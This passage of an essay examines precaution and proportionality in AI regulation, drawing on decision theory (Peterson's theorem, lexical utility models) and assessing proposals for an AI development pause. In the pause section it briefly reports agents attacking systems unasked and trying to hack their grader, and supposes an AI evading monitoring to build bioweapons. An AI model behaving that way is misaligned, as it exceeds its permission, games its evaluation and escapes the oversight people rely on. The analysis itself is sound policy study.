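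Aviation engineers cannot wait that long either, so they calculate the rate from how often the parts fail. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. The Rasmussen report on American reactors used similar reasoning, breaking an accident into smaller events, estimating the probability of each, and combining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) takes inspiration from that study, but points out that the method assumes people can broadly identify the possible failures in advance, which they often cannot do with AI.

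The calculation also fails for ordinary software. Two copies of the same program contain the same mistake, so they fail together. Khlaaf explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that software failures are systematic, so measurements of random failures cannot show that a program is safe. Engineers instead use more rigorous techniques to build programs that must reduce risk further.

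Safety engineers already work with software whose failure rate they cannot measure, and they demand more careful work rather than exempting it. This is a good reason not to exempt AI for a lack of statistics. But the engineers' techniques mostly assume that someone has specified what the program should do and can check each part against that specification. Nobody writes an AI model's internal numbers that way, and no equally trusted set of techniques exists for checking them.

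*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) suggests estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, where there is little or no historical data. Such an estimate could show that a system was far outside a tolerance. If a careful assessment put the annual risk of a disaster between one in 100 and one in 1,000, greater precision would hardly matter. But a broad band is much less useful for showing that a system is safe enough, because an overlooked type of failure could easily be more likely than one in a billion. Regulators who want AI held to the standards of aviation can therefore reasonably demand the same effort to find and prevent failures, but they should not expect that effort to produce a believable number.

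### AI and the climate

The company director and investor Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, argues that humanity has identified two risks to civilisation, climate change and loss of control over AI, but takes only the first seriously. He calls this difference unprincipled. Forty years of climate policy have produced the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. For loss of control over AI, he finds a handful of underfunded national institutes, some voluntary commitments and a small community of researchers.

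Chatonsky also describes how the two risks differ. Scientists can measure the climate and have studied it for decades, whereas the probability of losing control of AI is more uncertain and people disagree about how it would happen. But the worst outcome from AI could be more severe, come sooner and be harder to reverse.

The difference in evidence is a principled reason to treat the two hazards somewhat differently. It could justify spending much less on AI for now, especially on measures that would be wasted if the danger turned out to be imaginary. But it cannot justify spending so little on research into whether the danger is real, because such research is cheap compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply and more valuable when the evidence is poor. Chatonsky mainly proposes a United Nations panel on AI modelled on the climate panel. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published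 its preliminary report the following month, already does part of that job.

Treating AI like the climate would lead to different rules from treating it like a reactor. Nobody has to show that a coal-fired power station is safe for the climate before switching it on. Governments have mostly relied on reporting, subsidies, taxes and targets that tighten over decades. People can therefore choose the comparison that supports the rules they want for AI, whether strict ones based on reactors or gradual ones based on carbon emissions. Both comparisons are fair in some respects, so the choice between them needs to be justified.

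The legal scholar Claudia Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, finds a similar contrast within European law. The courts have made precaution a general principle, with no fixed limits on the technologies it covers, but in practice the European Union applies it far more readily to ecological risks than to digital ones. She attributes this partly to the EU's wish to stay competitive. Regulation can make companies less competitive, but that was also true for makers of pesticides and chemicals, so competitiveness alone can't explain why AI should be an exception.

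### Tighten one rule or loosen the other?

When officials find that they treat two hazards differently without a good reason, they can tighten the lax rule, loosen the strict one, or do some of both. Any of these satisfies the consistency requirement. The WTO guidelines explicitly allow a country to change the proposed level of protection, the older one, or both.

In July 1999 Australia lifted the salmon ban and increased the quarantine requirements for several other kinds of fish, according to *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon*, an account by its foreign ministry, DFAT. Under the new rules, imported ornamental fish needed health certificates and a period in quarantine on arrival, and whole sea fish generally needed a permit and a certificate, according to Taylor (2000), *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*.

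Canada complained again, but in February 2000 the panel found that ten of the eleven new measures complied with the agreement and that the treatment of the different fish no longer breached Article 5.5. The measure that failed kept salmon in quarantine unless it was ready for consumers, for example as skinless fillets. Australia's new risk analysis gave no reason for that condition. Australia relied on this analysis of each disease to reach an acceptable set of rules, since consistency alone would have allowed it to admit everything.

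The same choice arises with AI. If governments regulate AI more leniently than nuclear power, they could remove the inconsistency by relaxing the rules for reactors. People who think excessive caution about nuclear power has led to more coal smoke might welcome that. Others fear that lax standards for AI will spread. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments never settled how safe AI has to be, and that without such a standard, talk of an arms race has lowered safety thresholds.

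Past practice can also be a poor guide even for hazards with complete data, which the European Commission would use as its benchmark. The causes of road accidents are well known, yet they kill more than a million people a year. A regulator who held AI to the same standard could let it kill as many. Nuclear tolerances can be a poor guide too, because the industry has not always met them. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), which is more than twice the rate in the American guideline.

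A new AI rule is not unfair just because governments already tolerate greater dangers elsewhere, as AI companies might complain. A government that had to correct every lax rule before adopting a better one would never start. The WTO guidelines accept that temporary differences are hard to avoid unless a country changes all its comparable decisions at once, and suggest that it begin with the worst.

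To decide which rule to change, officials have to compare the gains and losses from changing each one. Suppose a government spends €100 million to save a life from one hazard and refuses to spend €1 million to save a life from another. Moving €100 million from the strict programme to the lax one would lose one life and save up to a hundred. This calculation is straightforward when both hazards kill a predictable number of people each year, but much harder when one of them might kill nobody or almost everybody.

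## Can the trade-off between catastrophe and cost be made exact?

Every definition of proportionality so far requires someone to judge how much a lower chance of catastrophe is worth. Decision theorists have tried to replace that judgement with an exact rule, but it is difficult to write one that gives catastrophe special weight and still meets the ordinary requirements of rational choice.

### Peterson's theorem

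The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that this is impossible, although four years earlier he had helped to defend the precautionary principle against other charges. Sunstein's complaint was that strong precaution forbids every option. Peterson's is that anyone who uses even a weak form of precaution to choose between actions must break some other rule that sensible people accept. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes the four conditions of his main theorem. In plainer words, they are:

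- Precaution. If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither chance is negligible, prefer the option that is sufficiently less likely to do so.
- Trade-offs. If the prospects for ordinary outcomes get worse, some non-negligible fall in the chance of catastrophe would make up for this exactly.
- Dominance. If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
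- Ordering. Preferences cover every pair of options and are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Peterson proved that no rule can satisfy all four. Because he found the other three reasonable, he blamed precaution.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a stronger version that does not need dominance. Some invented numbers show how the conflict arises. Suppose a difference in the chance of catastrophe is sufficient for the precaution condition to apply once it reaches one percentage point. A government starts with a policy that carries a 2% chance. Because it allows some trade-offs, it switches to a policy with a 2.4% chance that would make people much richer, then accepts 2.8% and then 3.2% for further gains in wealth. No single step reaches one percentage point, so the precaution condition does not apply to any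 of them. If the government's preferences are transitive, it must consider the last policy at least as good as the first. But the gap between the first and last policies is 1.2 points, so the precaution condition requires it to prefer the first.

The government could instead refuse any policy whose risk of catastrophe exceeds a fixed ceiling, such as 3%. Its preferences could then be transitive, but it might approve each of several chemicals separately and reject the whole set.

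### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the trade-off condition. Peterson himself describes precaution as the view that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if taking the risk could bring enormous benefits. Someone who believes this has no reason to accept the trade-off condition and can reject it without contradicting herself. Peterson conceded in his reply that the intuition behind the condition conflicts with precaution. *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) therefore argues that the theorem shows only where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. Which of the two to follow depends on how people value different outcomes.

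This is logically correct, but it commits the defender of precaution to a very strict view. Many defenders do accept trade-offs, and Stefánsson quotes Steel's remark that they often dismiss absolutist readings as "unfair distortions". Steel's own, narrower objection was that officials who have only rough grades, such as "strong evidence" or "a poor outcome", cannot say what increase in the chance of catastrophe would exactly offset a benefit. Stefánsson answers by replacing "exactly" with "at least", which still produces the contradiction. His example of an accepted trade-off is AI research. Many scholars warn that it could lead to catastrophe, but most people who know this still support it because it promises safer roads and more accurate diagnoses. They may be wrong, but a defender of precaution who agrees with them has to give up either the precaution condition or transitivity.

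*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) uses even weaker assumptions. It drops dominance and ordering and allows some outcomes to be incomparable. It assumes only that, in at least one pair of options, the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. The inconsistency is then almost immediate, because the precautionary condition never permits such an option. Still, the result makes clear that defenders have to decide whether any benefit could ever justify a substantially higher chance of catastrophe.

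Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's conditions require a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when nobody can write one. For example, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise. Peterson replied that the theorem does not depend on what anyone knows, only on whether the outcomes could be ranked, perhaps after more research. Boyer-Kassem accepted this for ranking outcomes by likelihood. Stefánsson points out that nobody has yet found a plausible exact rule for dangers that no one has thought of. The objection is therefore not much help to someone looking for an exact rule.

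The last objection is that Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the most likely way for each option to end in catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. The first method kills the repair team in one situation, which has a 20% chance. The second kills them in any of five situations, each with a chance of about 10%. Anyone cautious would choose the first, since its total risk is 20% and the second's is about 50%. Peterson's condition favours the second, because 10% is lower than 20%. Peterson answered that it is better to merge the five situations into one. Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson gave no general reason for merging them, and that each situation might be the explosion of a different device.

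Boyer-Kassem is right that this makes the condition a bad general rule. His objection weakens the theorem less, because Stefánsson can restrict the condition to cases where each option has only one possible catastrophe. If precaution conflicts with trade-offs and transitivity in those cases, adding more complicated cases will not remove the conflict.

In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson maintained that he could answer all the objections. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he would still keep precaution as a guide to what people should believe, with a preference for false positives. His theorem threatens Steel's if-then rules, which choose between policies, but not Steel's meta-rule, because it does not choose between them.

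### The lexical model

In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a precautionary rule that keeps transitivity but gives up the trade-offs. They called it a lexical utility model because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Stefánsson sets out the simplest version.

The model gives every outcome two scores. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. An option can turn out differently depending on the state of the world, so officials average each score over the possible states s₁ to sₙ:

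EU₁(A) = Σ u₁(A & sᵢ) × p(sᵢ | A)

EU₂(A) = Σ u₂(A & sᵢ) × p(sᵢ | A)

Here p(sᵢ | A) is the probability of state sᵢ if officials choose option A. Because u₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁(A) is minus the probability that A leads to catastrophe. Officials should choose B over A if EU₁(B) is higher, or if the two EU₁ values are equal and EU₂(B) is higher. So they first minimise the probability of catastrophe, and use ordinary expected value only to break ties.

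The rule satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough risk of it is worth taking for the chance of something better. Most people who drive to a party seem to accept this about their own deaths, since they take a small risk of a fatal crash to enjoy the evening.

The lexical rule can rank the remedies even when every one of them might cause a catastrophe, because one will usually have a lower probability of doing so than the rest. Steel's procedure cannot rank them in that case. The lexical rule can also distinguish a 5% chance of a given catastrophe from a 1% chance, which maximin cannot.

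### An example

Suppose a catastrophe has a 5.0% chance, and a restriction would reduce this to 4.9%. EU₁ is −0.050 without the restriction and −0.049 with it, so the restriction ranks higher.

The lexical rule ignores the cost of the restriction unless that cost would itself be a catastrophe or make one more likely. If the catastrophe would do €50 trillion of damage, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth €50 billion on average, and a simple cost-benefit analysis would support the restriction up to that price. Under the lexical rule, a government should adopt it whether it costs €50 billion, €500 billion or €5 trillion, subject to that exception.

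That exception can reverse the verdict. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the model to several catastrophes. If all are equally bad, officials should minimise the expected number that occur. Suppose the restriction also raises the probability of a second catastrophe, perhaps a war, from 1.0% to 1.2%.

| | No restriction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first catastrophe | 5.0% | 4.9% |
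| Probability of the second catastrophe | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.060 | 0.061 |

The government must now reject the restriction, even if it would make everyone richer. If the second probability rose only to 1.05%, the expected number would be 0.0595, and the government would again have to adopt the restriction, whatever it cost.

Steel and Bartha call a catastrophe terminal if nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference. For terminal catastrophes, officials should minimise the probability that at least one happens. Suppose the restriction raises the second probability to exactly 1.1%. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.060 with or without the restriction, so officials should choose the cheaper option and reject a costly restriction. But if the two catastrophes are terminal and independent, the probability of at least one is 5.95% without the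 restriction and about 5.946% with it. The government should then accept any ordinary cost to reduce that probability by about four thousandths of a percentage point.

Bartha and DesRoches defend the model partly on the practical ground that people often have to act without knowing the probabilities and values well enough to use standard decision theory. In those cases, a simple rule that puts catastrophe first may be good enough. Steel and Bartha likewise expect the model to produce better results in practice than one that demands precise probabilities.

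This defence works when officials know which option is safer but not by how much. For example, they can know that a second containment wall makes a reactor leak less likely without having a precise figure. The defence fails when a restriction makes one catastrophe less likely and another more likely. Whether the restriction is required then depends on which change is larger, so a small error in either estimate can turn an absolute requirement into an absolute prohibition.

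Treating all catastrophes as equally bad also causes a problem, as it did for Steel in the hurried vaccine case. If the vaccine would remove a 1% chance of a billion deaths but has a 2% chance of causing a million, the model rules it out, although the expected deaths are 20,000 with the vaccine and ten million without. Officials could add a further score for the worst catastrophes and give it priority over the others, but they would then have to justify two boundaries.

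Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) extend the model beyond health and the environment to ethical catastrophes, which could also be given special priority. They discuss rules that barred men who have sex with men from giving blood because HIV was more common in this group. If such discrimination also counts as a catastrophe, a small gain in the safety of donated blood no longer automatically justifies it.

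### Dividing a budget between catastrophes

Critics have often said that precaution provides no basis for dividing resources between several catastrophes, or between catastrophes and ordinary problems. Steel and Bartha address this by proving which distributions maximise lexical utility under different assumptions.

When catastrophes are equally bad, the rule implies that a government should spend each euro where it most reduces their expected number. If a billion euros spent on epidemics always reduces risk twice as much as a billion spent on asteroids, regardless of earlier spending, epidemics should get the whole budget. More often, the first billion spent on a risk reduces it the most. Suppose successive billions cut the risk from epidemics by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, and the risk from asteroids by 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. A government with €4 billion should then spend €2 billion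 on each.

So the model can divide a budget sensibly, but it doesn't limit the budget's size. A fifth billion would still reduce the risk from epidemics by 0.1 points, and under the model that reduction outweighs any number of schools or ordinary hospitals. The government should therefore keep spending until another euro no longer lowers the risk of catastrophe, or the spending itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

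Cost-benefit analysis gives a different answer. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one, considered alone, would be worth its cost. Paying to prevent one leaves people poorer, so paying to prevent the next hurts them more. The combined burden of many precautions therefore matters long before it becomes catastrophic in their analysis, unlike under Steel's test.

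### Stefánsson's trilemma

Bartha and DesRoches intended the model partly to answer the charge of incoherence. Stefánsson replies that it leads to one of three bad results: tiny differences have enormous consequences, people choose in circles, or they are not allowed to choose any option.

He illustrates this with a pandemic lockdown. Suppose a government has decided that 10,000 patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. All its experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and the government decides that the economic gain justifies staying open. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and predicts 10,000. The government cannot be certain that he is wrong, so staying open now carries some chance of catastrophe, and no economic gain can justify it, even though his prediction is only one patient above the other experts' maximum.

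Even if the country has exactly 9,999 beds, as a defender might say, and the next patient forces doctors to choose who gets one, the difference is still that one person goes without care, which is tragic but not infinitely worse.

Making the boundary vague instead would give the government circular preferences. Suppose 5,000 patients are clearly not a catastrophe and 15,000 clearly are, but no single patient ever makes the difference. The government can then compare a series of policies running from 5,000 patients to 15,000, each of which leads to one more patient than the policy before it and a large enough economic gain to be worth it. It should prefer each policy to the one before, but it should also prefer the first policy to the last, because the last leads to a catastrophe.

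The government could say that, somewhere in the middle of the series, it is indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies is better. If it may choose either, it can still move from policy to policy until it returns to the one it started with. If it may choose neither, it is paralysed, which is Sunstein's objection to strong precaution.

Stefánsson admits that real forecasts are never this exact. A realistic forecast would put the chance of exceeding 10,000 patients at, say, 12%, and moving the boundary by one patient would barely change that figure. This answers the story of the late expert well, but the same problem arises with small differences in probability. If another policy would lower the chance to 11.9%, the lexical rule requires the government to choose it at any ordinary cost.

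### Extinction and the particle collider

Stefánsson grants, only for the sake of argument, that human extinction may escape the problem of the boundary. Extinction either happens or does not, unlike a number of patients, which can fall just above or just below 10,000. A disaster that almost wipes out humanity leaves people who can rebuild, so it may differ from extinction in kind and not just in degree. The same might be true of the collapse of an ecosystem. But he notes that extinction might matter simply because it reduces the number of people who ever live, which does come in degrees.

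His second form of the trilemma applies even to extinction, because probabilities come in degrees whatever the outcome. In 2008, before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider at the European laboratory CERN, some critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They sued and lost, and CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead but could not have been 100% certain that the collider was safe. If the experiment raised the probability of extinction at all, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon it, however much physicists might learn from it.

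CERN could have set aside any risk below a minimum, such as one in a billion. But one more dissenting professor might then have pushed the estimate just above the minimum, and the experiment would have gone from permissible to forbidden, no matter what was lost by forbidding it. If the minimum is vague, the series of policies returns in another form. Suppose a country is repeatedly offered more national income in exchange for a tiny increase in the chance of extinction. Each offer looks better than the last, until the total risk is clearly too high to ignore.

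If staying put also carries some risk of extinction, the rule still selects the option with the lower probability of extinction, however small the difference. For extinction, it amounts to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

Someone could accept this result by treating extinction as infinitely bad. Stefánsson assumes it is not, and quotes the philosopher John Broome's argument that a finite species on a finite planet can suffer only a finite loss. He also concedes that supporters of strict priority may find his second form unsurprising, since it follows directly from the rule. He still thinks the lexical model could outperform its rivals in many real decisions, where time is short and information is poor.

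That seems too generous for decisions about extinction. Almost every large policy slightly changes the probability of extinction. A new motorway, for example, affects tax revenue, which pays for epidemic surveillance. Exact ties will therefore be extremely rare, and ordinary costs and benefits, which matter only in a tie, will almost never affect the decision. In practice, officials would avoid this by treating small differences as zero, but they would then be using a threshold that the model does not contain.

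### What happens to proportionality?

A lexical rule, which gives strict priority to avoiding catastrophe, removes the limit on cost that proportionality was meant to set. It overrides even Steel's efficiency requirement, which is much weaker than most legal tests. Suppose officials want to keep the probability of a catastrophe below 2%. One measure reduces it to 1.01% and costs €1 billion, while another reduces it to 1.00% and costs €500 billion. Both meet the target, so Steel's requirement favours the cheaper one. The lexical rule favours the €500 billion measure because it minimises the probability of catastrophe regardless of cost.

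Officials could restore the limit by treating all probabilities below 2% as equal. They would then choose the cheaper measure. But strict priority would still apply at the boundary, so they would have to choose a measure that brought the probability to 1.99% over one that left it at 2.01%, whatever the difference in cost.

Stewart suggests reversing the order, so that officials consider trade-offs first and use precaution to choose among the options that remain. They start with a range of probabilities that the evidence allows. They keep only the options that have the best expected value under at least one of these probabilities, then choose the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

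In the following example, a catastrophe would do €1,000 billion of damage and has a 1% to 10% chance of happening. A partial restriction removes nine-tenths of the risk, and a ban removes all of it. The figures are expected costs in billions of euros, including the cost of the measure.

| | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 |
| Partial restriction, costing 40 | 41 | 50 |
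| Ban, costing 200 | 200 | 200 |

The ban is not the best option at any probability in the range, so officials discard it. Doing nothing could lead to a loss of 100 and the partial restriction to a loss of at most 50, so they choose the restriction. The lexical rule would require the ban.

Stewart's rule gives precaution a role, since someone confident that the chance was 1% would do nothing. It also limits cost. But the limit is only as good as the range of probabilities, and under severe uncertainty the range may be so wide that officials can discard very little. The rule also requires a finite value for the catastrophe, which strict priority did not. If the damage were €20,000 billion instead of €1,000 billion, the ban would survive the first step and be chosen at the second, so whoever chooses that figure sets what Munthe calls the price of precaution.

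## Would a pause in AI development meet the requirements?

A pause can mean anything from one company delaying one model by six weeks to a worldwide ban with no end date. Whether a pause meets Steel's requirements depends on which activities stop, who stops them, what triggers the pause and what ends it.

### The proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief the institute published the following month, limits the pause to the riskiest and most resource-intensive experiments. The pause would last at least six months, until developers had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Under a strict reading of that condition, it could have lasted decades. No company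 paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds this unsurprising because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that leading developers passed years ago. The AI researcher David Krueger also wants enforceable international limits. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he thinks the most robust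 method would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

In 2026, Anthropic's policy institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but does not ask for a pause. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development.

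In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating companies in democratic countries, then coordinating governments worldwide. He says pacing does not mean halting training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some delay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (its internal numbers) and improve its alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend). If a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models.

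| Proposal | What stops | What sets it off | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | Nothing further | Protocols that ensure safety, after at least six months |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing further | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations | The treaty taking effect | No fixed date |
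| Anthropic's conditional offer, 2026 | Frontier development, or part of it | Rivals verifiably doing the same | Not stated |
| Anthropic's waiting period, 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Each model that advances the frontier | 14 days passing |
| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | A model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days passing, unless an agency extends it |

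### A target and a standard of evidence

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If this is right, governments must do something, but the obligation does not determine whether they should impose a pause or, say, compulsory testing. Steel's procedure is supposed to help them choose.

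Suppose officials set a safety target of avoiding any policy that could lead to 100 million deaths, or to people permanently losing control of their future to AI systems or a small group of other people. The figure is arbitrary, though it is more than the number killed in the Second World War. This harm condition covers catastrophes caused by a pause as well as those caused by AI.

Of the three illustrative grades used earlier for the knowledge condition (speculation, mechanism and precedent), speculation is too lenient, because anyone can imagine a disaster that follows from pausing. So officials have to ask for a mechanism.

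The evidence for the threat from AI seems to reach that grade. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but far less bad than 100 million deaths. Something worse could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. Felstead quotes Anthropic's concern that rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

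In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. But Decker also says an AI might eventually do so by evading its monitoring systems long enough to make biological weapons, or by convincing governments that they are under nuclear attack. This is a disagreement more about when AI could kill everyone than about how. If Decker is right, governments have time to try cheaper measures before a pause.

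### What harm could a pause do?

Critics of a pause mention at least five harms. The grades below are judgements, and most depend on how governments or companies design the pause.

| Possible harm | Could it meet the harm condition? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful developers take the lead | Yes | Mechanism, if some developers carry on |
| Progress is faster afterwards | Yes | Mechanism, if chips and methods keep improving |
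| Power becomes concentrated | Only if it is permanent | Speculation for an early pause, mechanism for a late one |
| States fight over enforcement | Yes, between nuclear powers | Mechanism, if the rules rely on force |
| People lose medical and economic benefits | Yes, if the pause lasts for years | Mechanism |

**Less careful developers.** Decker argues that AI companies can afford expensive precautions only if they have a lead, so if the leaders pause, the companies behind them will catch up and everyone will take more risks. Supporters of a pause can't easily dismiss this argument, because if careless development could be catastrophic, so could a careless company taking the lead. The only other premise is that some companies would keep developing AI during a pause, and the response to the 2023 letter supports it.

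However, a pause is not always inconsistent when rivals carry on. If they would have built the same dangerous system at the same time anyway, the pause fails to prevent a catastrophe but does not cause one, so it is useless rather than inconsistent. A pause does fail Steel's consistency test if the companies that stop are more careful than the ones that overtake them, or would have used their lead to make everyone safer.

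A pause could make AI progress faster once it ends. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year and a pause lasts two years. When it ends, a developer could use four times as much at once, and nobody would have studied the models in between. People call this an overhang. wolajacy (2026) predicts nearly the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, that markets are easily spooked, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" that leaves only the slow improvement of chips. Critics of a pause cannot count both harms in full, since chips will not pile up if investors stop paying for them. Officials could also reduce an overhang by letting developers resume in small steps.

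**Concentrated power.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the proposal may be sincere but thinks the extra time would also help the leading companies strategically. Under this harm condition, permanent rule by a small group would be a catastrophe, while higher prices and a few entrenched firms would be bad for customers but not catastrophic. An early pause makes such rule less likely because nobody yet has an AI powerful enough to rule with.

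A late pause is more dangerous than an early one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, whose first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. *Contra Scott on SURA*, by the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026), describes how the second would work. Those companies would widen their lead as much as they can, pause together just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, make one system safe, and release it just before anyone else catches up. Buterin objects that this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate everyone else. The consistency test gives his objection some support. During such a pause, a few companies would hold systems far more powerful than anything their governments had, so the mechanism for a permanent seizure of power would be about as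 plausible as the mechanism for losing control of the AI.

**Conflict over enforcement.** A government that believes a foreign data centre could end the world has a reason to attack it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy such a data centre by airstrike. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting a wider war, but an attack on a nuclear-armed state could easily escalate. A treaty that authorises attacks on nuclear powers could therefore plausibly lead to more than 100 million deaths. A treaty that relies on inspections, trade penalties and control of the few factories that can make advanced chips is much safer, though somebody might still use force if those measures fail.

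**Lost benefits.** Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of all deaths, and each year of pause delayed this by a year, then each year of pause would cause 20 million more deaths, and a five-year pause would reach the threshold of 100 million. This estimate is probably too high for a short pause, since new drugs would still need trials and doctors could keep using existing models. But supporters of a pause cannot easily call the harm speculative, because much the same abilities would make AI both dangerous and useful to medicine.

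Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. The arithmetic supports this if the threat is extinction. With eight billion people alive, a one-year pause that led to 20 million deaths would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. As in the hurried vaccine case, Steel's test does not make this comparison. A six-year pause would fail the test because pausing and not pausing both meet the harm condition on similar evidence, even though the possible harm is 120 million deaths in one case and everyone's death in the other.

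A supporter of a long pause could narrow the harm condition to extinction and permanent loss of control. This has a justification apart from defending the pause, since humanity can recover from almost anything else. The delayed cures would then no longer count, however many people died waiting for them. But wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would also be a permanent loss, and a worse one than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace thinks a pause is unlikely to last forever, because people would not forget about something so valuable. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times. The long stall in American nuclear construction supports Grace's view less well, but a stall of a few decades is still not permanent.

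### Who has to stop?

A permanent pause by one company alone is the kind most likely to make things worse. Some activists still want this, under the slogan "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a milder version, in which one leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, moves people to safety work and products, and resumes training if others do not pause in response.

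Some invented numbers show why the option to resume matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if a careful company stays in front, 10% if a careless rival overtakes it, and 2% if both pause. Let q be the probability that the rival follows. If the careful company stops for good, the chance of catastrophe is

2% × q + 10% × (1 − q),

which is below 5% only if q is more than 62.5%. If it resumes when the rival ignores it, having lost part of its lead, the 10% might fall to 6%. Stopping is then worthwhile if q is more than 25%.

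Steel's test gives a similar result, though it uses grades of evidence instead of probabilities. A permanent stop by a careful company fails the test because the mechanism by which it could cause catastrophe is as well supported as the one behind the original threat. The mechanism is weaker in Irving's version because the company gives up less, but six weeks is still a lot when, as Amodei says, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

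Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the whole calculation. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, likewise thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. These arguments rely on the difference between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one, which Steel dismisses for governments. A company's position is different because if it stops, someone else builds the dangerous system. The company could therefore have a moral reason to stop even where a government had no precautionary reason to make it stop.

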